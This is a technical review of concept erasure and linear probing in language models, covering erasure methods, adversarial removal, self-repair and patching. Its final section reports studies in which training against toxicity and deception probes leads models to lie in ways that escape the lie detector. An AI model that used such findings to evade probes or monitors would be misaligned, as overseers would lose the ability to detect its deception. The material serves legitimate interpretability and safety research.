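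After ordinary linear erasure, a kernel classifier could still identify gender in GloVe and BERT vectors with over 99 percent accuracy. Erasure with a kernel stopped classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels recovered the concept. After 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe vectors, a network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy, whereas a classifier with a Gaussian kernel did no better than chance.

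*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that aims to match the classes' entire distributions instead of just their means. LEOPARD learns a projection onto a chosen number of dimensions. Its loss uses a Gaussian kernel to measure the distance between the classes' distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. In practice, training doesn't match the means well enough, so the better version of LEOPARD applies a LEACE projection first.

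Several methods were compared by training small nonlinear networks on the edited vectors. FaRM and the kernel-based KRaM, two earlier methods, train a network to disperse the vectors within each class. Word similarity in the table is the correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and human ratings. The tweets come from DIAL, a collection labelled by whether the language resembles African-American or Standard American English. Researchers use this label as a stand-in for race.

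| Method | GloVe: gender recovered (chance 50.0%) | GloVe: word similarity | Biographies: gender recovered (chance 53.5%) | Biographies: profession accuracy | Tweets: race recovered (chance 50.0%) | Tweets: sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100.0% | 0.70 | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 | 98.6% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
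| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE | 51.8% | 0.64 | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Linear erasure can miss a lot, as the row for LEACE shows. *LEACE* reports that after erasure on BERT's vectors for the biographies, logistic regression predicts gender no better than chance, but a small nonlinear network still recovers it 98.6 percent of the time. Profession accuracy hardly changes because the edit is so slight.

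The number of dimensions that LEOPARD had to remove is a better guide to redundancy than the number of INLP rounds. For the biographies result in the table, it kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Recovery fell gradually, to 93.7 percent with 700 dimensions left, 79.7 percent with 500 and 59.7 percent with 250, so no small group of dimensions held the nonlinear information about gender.

Many professions in the biographies have far more men than women, so a vector that identifies the profession also gives a clue to the gender. An eraser can remove that clue only by removing information about professions, so gender can be hard to erase even if BERT doesn't store hundreds of copies of it. In the tweets, which were balanced so that sentiment was independent of race, FaRM and KRaM reduced the recovery of race to near chance and lowered sentiment accuracy by about two points. That contrast suggests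 much of the damage in the biographies came from the correlation between gender and profession, although the two datasets also used different encoders.

### Removal by gradient pressure

The erasers above edit vectors after the network produces them. Adversarial training instead trains the network to remove the concept. An encoder turns the text into a vector h, one classifier predicts the main task from h, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from h. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss and the encoder's weights to raise it.

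A gradient-reversal layer between h and the adversary lets one backward pass train both the adversary and the encoder. The layer leaves h unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the adversary receives the ordinary gradient, and the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. The adversary amounts to a nonlinear probe that is refitted at every step, which is the strongest form of the refitting Nanda worries about.

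The standard cautionary result is from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). Elazar and Goldberg trained LSTMs, a type of network common before transformers, on about 160,000 tweets per dataset to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They tried to remove race, using the DIAL dataset, and age and gender, using the PAN16 dataset. They balanced every combination of task label and attribute, so knowing the attribute didn't help with the task and chance accuracy was always 50 percent.

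The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50 percent and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and used the same tweets to train a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary.

| Task and attribute | Attribute recovered, no adversary | Attribute recovered after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
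| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable signal in the first case and much less in the last two. The remaining signal was not merely a result of overfitting. In the first case, race recovery was 59.7 percent on tweets that had played no part in training, higher than the 56.0 percent on the original development set, which was held out to track progress during training.

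Strengthening the adversary had mixed results. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 to as many as 8,000 units reduced gender recovery to 55.4 percent but didn't reduce race recovery in the sentiment task. A larger λ helped in some cases, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing. Using five adversaries at once lowered race recovery to 54.8 percent, but using two raised it to 57.4 percent, and with ten the network couldn't learn the main task. Periodically restarting the adversary from fresh weights brought no further improvement.

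When Elazar and Goldberg correlated race with sentiment, by drawing 80 percent of the tweets in each sentiment class from one group, more information about race survived adversarial training. They still tested recovery on balanced data, so a classifier couldn't infer race from sentiment alone. The classifier recovered race 73.5 percent of the time without an adversary and 60.6 percent with one. Most of the stronger adversaries made recovery easier, and only the ensemble of five reduced it, to 58.6 percent. A concept that helps with the task seems harder to remove, which fits the results from small networks in the previous section, but this experiment covers only one task and one attribute.

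When an adversary's accuracy is at chance, this shows only that its current weights can't extract the concept from the current encoder's output. Both networks change at every step, and the encoder can keep changing how it represents the information before the adversary adapts, without discarding it. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case. One of its losses penalized high adversary probabilities for the correct class. With only two classes, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one. An adversary that is always wrong still reveals the correct class, because its predictions can be reversed.

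Their other loss increases the entropy of the adversary's prediction, and it worked much better. They put an extra two-layer network, the scrubber, between BERT and the classifiers. On PAN16, a classifier fitted afterwards predicted gender with an accuracy only 0.8 points above chance and age with an accuracy 4.7 points above chance, while accuracy on the main task hardly changed. Race in the DIAL tweets was harder to remove. Accuracy in predicting it was 8.2 points above chance, down from 31.2 without the adversary. These results are the best evidence that adversarial removal can succeed, because both the adversary and a fresh probe failed to recover gender.

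The removal succeeded only at the scrubber's output, the layer that the adversary read. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also fitted probes to BERT's output, just before the scrubber, and found that it still contained information about gender and age. The probes recovered gender there with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 62.3, compared with 48.6 after the scrubber and 50 for random guessing. For age, the score before the scrubber was 62.4, slightly higher than the 59.0 in a model trained without an adversary.

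These are older results from small encoders trained on tasks with a few labels. In 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger still described gradient reversal and kernel erasure as falling short of full removal. The newer work also measures nonlinear recovery and damage side by side. The subgroup distinction in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is another reason to distrust an adversary whose accuracy is at chance, because accuracy averaged over a dataset can miss a code that is readable within each task class.

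### When the probe itself is off target

All of these methods use labels or a fitted classifier to locate the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the classifier can learn the wrong direction even under ideal conditions. They assume that the concept has its own features, separate from the task's, and that these alone predict the concept perfectly. Even then, a probe trained to maximize the margin can put weight on the task's features.

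For example, suppose each input has a profession feature t and a gender feature g, and the label is the sign of g. For half the inputs, g is 1 or −1 and t has the same value. For the rest, g is 3 or −3 and t is 1 or −1 at random. A probe that uses only g and a probe with equal weights on t and g both classify every input correctly. The closest inputs are 1 away from the first probe's boundary and 1.41 away from the second's. Maximizing the margin therefore selects the mixed probe, although t adds nothing to the accuracy.

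One round of INLP projects out the mixed direction, which turns the profession feature into (t − g)/2. An input with t = 1 and g = 3 gets −1, so a profession classifier that did not depend on gender before now gives the wrong answer because of gender. An input with t = 1 and g = −3 gets 2. Gender can still be read perfectly for every input with g = 3 or −3. A second round would remove the one remaining dimension, and both features with it.

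Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the task's features separate the concept's classes among the inputs nearest the boundary. They make a similar argument for adversarial training. Several mixtures of task and concept features can reduce an adversary to chance accuracy while the main classifier makes no errors. Of these, the mixture with the largest margin for the main task may include the concept.

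Their experiments on four datasets, including sentiment analysis and natural language inference, agree with the theory. As the correlation between task and concept grew, INLP removed more of the task's features, until the main classifier did no better than chance. When they applied INLP to a classifier that didn't use the concept, the classifier either began to use the concept or became less accurate. On most of the datasets, adversarial removal left about as much of the concept as there was in an ordinary classifier. The same problem affects amnesic probing, which erases a concept and infers from the damage whether the model relied on it.

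The proof assumes a classifier that maximizes the margin, so it doesn't apply directly to LEACE. But correlation is a problem for any method that erases every predictor of a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even after an eraser has removed the direction for grammatical number, the verb still reveals the number. To remove all information about number, the eraser would also have to remove the identity of the verb.

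Guerner and colleagues therefore measure erasure after breaking the correlation. They take the concept part of one activation vector, combine it with the rest of another, and see what the model predicts. By this measure, the directions that LEACE found in GPT-2 and Llama 2 accounted for 64 percent of the models' information about the concepts on average. For grammatical number in English, the share was 76 to 78 percent. They couldn't tell whether LEACE missed the remainder because correlated features had skewed its directions or because the models encoded that information nonlinearly.

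A frozen probe in a training loss has the same weakness. If its weight vector w mixes toxicity with the vocabulary that usually accompanies it, training can lower the score by weakening only the vocabulary signal. An investigator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the concept had moved.

### An edit is not a training run

The damage from an edit is a poor estimate of how much removal would harm a network that can adapt, because the later layers still have the weights they learned for the original activations. LLaMA-7B did badly without linear information about part of speech, even though nonlinear traces of it probably survived, as they did for gender in BERT. With more training, its later layers might have learned to use those traces. Even a small adjustment helped in the biographies, where LEACE reduced profession accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent and refitting the final classifier raised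 it to 78.1.

An edit also avoids difficulties that training would face. LEACE computes its change from the labels and applies it to the activations, while gradient descent has to produce the change through weights that also process everything else. Whatever a nonlinear probe recovers after the edit was already in the activations. A recovery rate of 98.6 percent shows that gender had other traces that a network might use, but not that training with a penalty on a linear probe would make the network use them.

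Adversarial training follows gradients, but in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced datasets the attribute didn't help the network with its task, so what the later classifier recovered is more like a leftover than a hidden concept. To observe hiding, an experiment has to penalize the probe's score while the task still depends on the concept. *LEACE* proposes something similar as future work, erasing a concept at every layer throughout training, but leaves open whether gradient descent would get around the erasure with a completely nonlinear code.

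## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A task can depend on a concept without depending on the direction that a probe reads. For example, a network may represent toxicity along two directions, only one of which later layers use. A probe can easily find the unused direction, because logistic regression is fitted to separate the labels, regardless of what later layers use.

The two-number example shows how easily training can hide a concept from such a probe. Suppose the output depends only on a₂, and a₁ follows the concept but nothing in the network uses it. On toxic text the loss is (a₂ − 1.2)² + a₁², and training starts at (1.0, 1.2). With the same step size as before, each step multiplies a₁ by 0.8. After ten steps a₁ is 0.11, compared with 0.33 when the output used both numbers. Training never changes a₂, so the task error stays at zero. The probe's reading falls toward zero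 while the network uses the concept exactly as before.

A model can start using a direction that was originally a by-product. In one language model, a probe direction began to affect the output after training had rewarded it. But the direction's role before training largely determines how much abandoning it reduces the model's performance.

### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe's accuracy may come from the probe rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-label control that Belinkov's review describes. They probed the language model ELMo for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

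A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6 percent and barely lowered its accuracy on the real ones. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers, because the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real labels but the second had the larger gap between real and random labels.

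Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

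Neither control tests whether the model uses the property that the probe reads. A property can be easy to read for reasons unrelated to memorization and still have no effect on the model's output.

### Deleting a property and watching the output

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties. They erased these properties from its final activations with INLP and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

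| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

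A probe could read where phrases start, but erasing that information didn't make the model worse at predicting words. The information was a by-product at this layer, and a penalty could have removed it without reducing performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy didn't correlate with importance for word prediction.

The result is specific to the layer and the task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When BERT had to guess a masked word instead of one it could see, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, slightly more than random removal did.

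INLP also removes a lot besides the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the test with more precise erasure methods. In two of its three cases, random removal hurt the main task more than INLP did, so the INLP result was not evidence that the model used the property. With the more precise methods, random removal did not hurt the task more than targeted removal did.

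Removing too little can be just as misleading. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to track a running state, such as whether the number of ones in a binary string so far is odd. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the networks' performance on this task and a similar one by only 0 to 4.9 percent. But a probe fitted after the deletion was as accurate as the original, because other directions carried the same information. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the networks could do without that information.

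Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions. This reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9 percent.

The tenth combination was Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, on the odd-or-even task. In one of its four training runs, removing 23 directions left a new linear probe with 51.4 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, but the network still solved the task. It may have relied on a nonlinear trace, which the erasure doesn't cover. That would look just like a hidden concept, although training included no penalty on a probe.

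Deleting a single direction helps to estimate how much performance a network would lose by evading one frozen probe, because the penalty acts only on that direction. It doesn't show whether the network needs the concept. Jiang's results suggest that the most readable layer can be a poor place for a frozen probe. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets are nested, a probe at layer 23 was 99.0 percent accurate, but deleting its direction lowered the model's performance by only 0.7 points. Deleting the probe's direction at layer 19 lowered it by 46.3 points. In all three pretrained models on this task, the layer where deletion did the most damage came before the most readable one.

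### When later layers compensate

Even a precise deletion can mislead, because later layers can make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer in a language model was removed, another layer compensated. The models were trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain the effect.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads, the units of an attention layer. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, which is the token's raw score before conversion to a probability. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. They found such repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between prompts. Possibly 30 percent of the repair came from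 normalization. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so normalization divides by a smaller number and magnifies what remains.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", and on sentences like this the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Three heads contribute much of this lead, but removing all three changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Judged by deletion alone, the three main heads look unimportant, and so do the backups, because they contribute little while the main heads are working.

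Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component in the intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the main heads and then retest every other head. This ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

The backups may have been active all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers weakened this signal in steps and then reversed it, rather than only deleting it. Of 81 directions later in the model, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those pushed against the main signal. These 52 were already active in the unmodified model.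 Because they were responding to the main signal, removing it also weakened their opposition, and the verdict partly survived.

Self-repair can make a concept that the network uses look unused. If an investigator deletes the direction that a retrained probe found and the output doesn't change, that direction may still have been the main route, with a backup taking over after the deletion. Self-repair should also make evasion easier. If a penalty suppresses the main route and the rest of the network restores most of the output, the task loss rises only slightly, so it does little to stop training from suppressing the probed direction.

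### When a patch creates its own route

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. A researcher runs the network on input A, stores an activation, and inserts it while the network processes input B. To patch only along a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces h_B with

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) · v

If v carries a concept that the network uses, the output for B should change as if B had A's value of the concept.

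Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the output can change in this way even when the network doesn't normally use v. In their smallest example, the network takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ adds 2 to both entries. This turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been patched. The patch changes the output because it carries the difference in h₁ between the two inputs into h₂, which affects the output but doesn't normally vary.

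The same thing happened in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names. In the hidden layer of one MLP, they found a direction along which patching cut the right name's lead by 46.7 percent. After they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the patch cut the lead by only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole hidden layer increased the lead by 8 percent. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7 percent, so the wrong name came out ahead on average, and it flipped 74.8 percent of the answers. Removing the corresponding part of this direction made little difference.

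Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply the same check to h₃, the direction that really carries the signal in the small example. Without the part of h₃ that the output weights ignore, the patch keeps only 20 percent of its effect, so the check would reject a genuine direction. The effect is this small because the remaining part is shorter than 1. Rescaled to length 1, it gives the full effect, but so does the remaining part of the misleading direction. With or without rescaling, the check can't identify the genuine direction in such a small network.

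Wu and colleagues also regard the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, because it flipped only 4.2 percent of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one can matter without flipping an answer by itself. The small effect of patching the whole MLP layer is the better evidence that the model doesn't normally use this route.

Patching can also make an unused trace of a concept appear to be in use, which is the opposite of the error that self-repair causes. A retrained probe's direction might combine a trace of toxicity that later layers ignore with a direction that ordinary text never activates but that later layers would respond to. Patching along the combined direction would then change the output, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the network had hidden the concept and was still using it.

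### What feeds the probe and what feeds the output

Another approach is to trace where the probe's score comes from. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replaced the MLPs of two small language models with transcoders, networks that reproduce an MLP's output from a few features at a time. For each prompt they found the features that contributed to a probe's score and those that contributed to the next token. They then removed one group at a time. In Gemma-2-2B the results were:

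| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truthfulness score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the probe's own features lowered the toxicity score by 60 percent without changing any next token. Training could presumably also remove much of this probe's signal with little effect on the model's output. The two features that mattered most were in the first layer and responded to slurs, expletives and insults to a person's intelligence, which suggests that the probe relied heavily on vocabulary.

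The groups separate cleanly partly because Palit and colleagues chose each one for mattering to one target and not the other. The shared features are more informative. Removing them lowered both scores the most and often changed the next token, so both probes were reading at least some information that the model uses. Testing only the next token can also miss information that the model uses later. A model that continues a report about harassment with the word "removed" may not need its representation of toxicity until several words later.

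### Accurate probes that fail on new text

A probe can classify almost perfectly while relying on something incidental. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the "honest" and "dishonest" versions with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrases of the same kind of questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

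A probe can also detect differences caused by fine-tuning itself. When Zolfaghari trained two versions of the model on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with honesty, a probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated them was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, so this effect probably doesn't account for the whole result. Zolfaghari attributes the failure on paraphrases to the wording of the questions, but that can't be the full explanation, because the same probes reached 0.91 to 1.00 on exam questions from a different dataset.

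Steering didn't show whether the direction affects the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction to the activations raised the rate of wrong answers from 53 to 80 percent, but subtracting it at the same strength also raised the rate, to 78 percent. The steered text was often just repeated fragments, which the scoring method still classified as right or wrong answers. Because steering at this strength often disrupted the model's writing, the results can't show what the direction does in normal use.

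*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found that a probe can miss information that the activations contain. Yoo and Skapars fitted a deception probe to role-playing scenarios and applied it to three other kinds of deception, where its AUROC was between 0.606 and 0.874. Probes fitted to the new data, using only 100 directions taken from the role-playing activations, reached 0.869 to 0.950. The original probe had used a combination of directions that didn't generalize to the new data. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the model uses any of these directions.

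In both studies, a probe's score falls when the text changes, even though the network stays the same. Training that changes what a model writes also changes the text researchers score the probe on, so the score can fall after training for the same reason and look like evasion.

### When two labels agree during fitting

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines a related problem with probes for truth. It uses a simple game in which the prompt states a secret bit and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite.

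| User | Secret bit | Expected answer | Score of a probe that tracks the bit | Score of a probe that tracks the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Low | High |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | High | Low |

With allies, the bit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies gets the same labels whether it is supposed to detect the bit or the expected answer, so the data can't determine which one it tracks. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe that tracks the bit has an AUROC of 1 as a truth detector, and a probe that tracks the expected answer has an AUROC of 0.

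Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, without a probe in the reward, until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted to conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the last layer. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, which suggests that the model had not learned to hide the truth.

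If the layer had stored only the user's role and the expected answer, each along its own direction, the bit would have been in a two-sign code that no linear probe can read. The second probe did read the bit, so the layer must have stored it in some more direct form.

A probe's score can collapse even if the network still stores the truth in the same place and the probe still measures the same quantity. This can happen when two labels that used to agree start to differ because of the network's new behaviour. Researchers can guard against this by fitting and testing the probe on cases where the labels differ, if they have labelled examples of deception. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the probe failures that others have reported after reinforcement learning.

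The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the separation of the labels may not account for its whole advantage. It may also have read the bit from a retained copy of the prompt, which states it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation could still read the bit perfectly in the later layers, but none of the trained or instructed models lied reliably in that version.

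Retraining a probe can also create an apparent collapse. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Probes refitted to the ally conversations under each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival conversations, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Frozen probes aren't always better. In the version with the comparison, frozen probes from the original game fell as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000.

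Steering along the direction of the probe that read the truth best also changed the model's answers less. Jayabahu steered a version of Gemma-2-9B that followed an instruction to deceive, and counted how often it told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. This share ranged from 37 to 52 percent when steering along the direction fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals, and from 16 to 93 percent when steering along the direction fitted only to allies. Each test added the same vector on every trial, so even the larger effect could reflect a general bias toward answering 1 rather than the model's use of the bit.

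## Language models trained with a probe's score

In some experiments that trained a language model on a probe's score, the probe still worked afterwards. In others, the score improved while the behaviour it was meant to track stayed bad or got worse. The outcome depends largely on whether the score is used in the loss, in the choice of preference pairs, in the labels a reward is based on, or in the reward itself.

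### In the loss

Wehner and Fritz put the score of their toxicity probe into the loss and passed gradients through it. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B for one pass over 10,000 toxic comments, first without a penalty, then with one frozen probe, and then with ten frozen probes that took turns during training. The penalty's weight was λ = 1. The last three columns of the table give AUROCs. The run without a penalty used no probes in training, so its "probes in the loss" value is a baseline.

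| Training | Toxic replies | Probes in the loss | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The probes used in the loss ended 0.016 to 0.032 below the baseline, but probes fitted after training did as well as those fitted in the run without a penalty. Linear probes could still detect toxicity, perhaps along a slightly different direction.

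The penalty barely changed the model's behaviour either. The original model gave toxic replies to 22 percent of the test prompts, and the rate was higher after all three runs. With 100 test prompts, the gap between 38 and 35 percent is three replies, which could easily be chance. A much larger λ made little difference. In a separate series with ten probes used in turn, the toxicity rate was 40 percent without a penalty, 37 percent at λ = 1 and 34 percent at λ = 1,000.

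A likely reason for the small effect on AUROC is that every training text was toxic and the probe scored a single activation vector, averaged over a whole batch. Training could lower that score by shifting all activations the same distance in the direction opposite to w, which doesn't change the order of the scores and so doesn't affect AUROC. Wehner and Fritz also believe the order stayed much the same.

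In the harmfulness study described earlier, training with the same kind of loss stopped the frozen probe from detecting harmfulness at all, even though the answers remained harmful. In both experiments, a newly fitted probe still worked.

### In the choice of preference pairs

In their DPO runs, Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to rank replies that the original model had written. In another run, for comparison, they ranked the replies with the text classifier that had supplied the probe's labels. The original model's toxicity rate in this experiment was 23 percent.

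| Replies ranked by | Toxic replies | Probes used for ranking | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, probes did worst after the run that hadn't used a probe in training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's rankings preserves the distinctions the probe reads, because the model still has to make them. This is possible, but a model trained on the text classifier's rankings also has to tell toxic replies from harmless ones.

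Another explanation involves the labels. The AUROCs measure agreement with the text classifier, and the first run trained the model to lower that same classifier's score. The replies that the classifier still called toxic were rare, and they may have been borderline cases that any probe would find hard. If the 0.770 came from 100 replies, 11 of them toxic, its standard error would be about 0.09. Each result comes from a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz describe the measurements as noisy, so the ranking of the methods could easily change in a repeat.

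The average cosine between the ten probes' weight vectors was only 0.25, so a shift directly against one probe's w moves another probe's reading about a quarter as far. Held-out probes are therefore a useful check, and ten probes should be harder to evade than one. But the models hardly evaded even a single probe, so the experiment couldn't show how much the variety helps.

### In the labels behind a reward

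The lie-detector study by Cundy and Gleave used about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. They used 5 percent of the examples to fit a linear lie detector to the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then labelled the rest with the detector.

The detector's AUROC was 0.993, but the outcome of training depended on its true positive rate, the share of lies it caught at a given threshold. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged only one truthful answer in a thousand, it caught most of the lies. To catch more than 99 percent of them, it had to flag over 10 percent of the truthful answers.

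Cundy and Gleave turned their reward values (1 for the truth, −1 for a detected lie and 2 for an undetected one) into simulated preferences, choosing a lie worth R over the truth with probability

exp(R) / (exp(R) + exp(1))

An undetected lie therefore wins 73 percent of the time. The paper says a detected lie wins 5 percent of the time, but the formula gives 12 percent.

These rewards don't favour indiscriminate lying. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of

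−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if t is below one third. Even the weakest detectors in the study caught about that many. A model that lied most of the time and still did well must therefore have found lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss.

When the detector's true positive rate was below about 70 percent, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85 percent of their answers and almost always escaped the detector used in training. One model lied 93 percent of the time after training with a detector whose true positive rate was 57 percent, while another lied 8 percent of the time after training with one at 95 percent. With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the detector got weaker, and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. A DPO model trained with a detector at 82 percent lied 15 percent of the time, compared with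 22 percent for the original Llama model.

Both methods used the same labelled data, so the difference comes from the algorithm. GRPO trains the model on its own answers, so if some of them contain a kind of lie that escapes detection, training can make that kind common. DPO trains the model on one fixed pair of answers per question, so the model learns how often the labels favour lies overall but has much less opportunity to learn which lies escape detection.

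An accurate detector helped partly because it missed few lies, which left GRPO's reward model with few examples of undetected lies to learn from. When Cundy and Gleave tried a reward model that learned the exact point values, it recognized undetected lies better, and GRPO then produced deceptive models even with somewhat more accurate detectors. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn from, so a detection rate that is safe for an 8-billion-parameter model may be too low for a stronger one.

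The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a true positive rate of about 70 percent, GRPO models with a penalty coefficient β below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90 percent of the time, and a larger β reduced lying towards zero. At a true positive rate of about 90 percent, β mattered much less. This fits the earlier calculation with the veiled insult, where a KL penalty blocked a rare kind of text until β became too small. For DPO, β had no clear effect. Cundy and Gleave doubt that large KL penalties are practical for frontier models, because training methods for reasoning models use ever smaller ones.

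In the main results, the detector always read the original model's activations, even when another model had written the text. The results therefore show evasion only in the text, and they can't show whether deception also moved to a different direction inside the trained models. The detector still had some signal, since many undetected lies scored well above truthful answers, just below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

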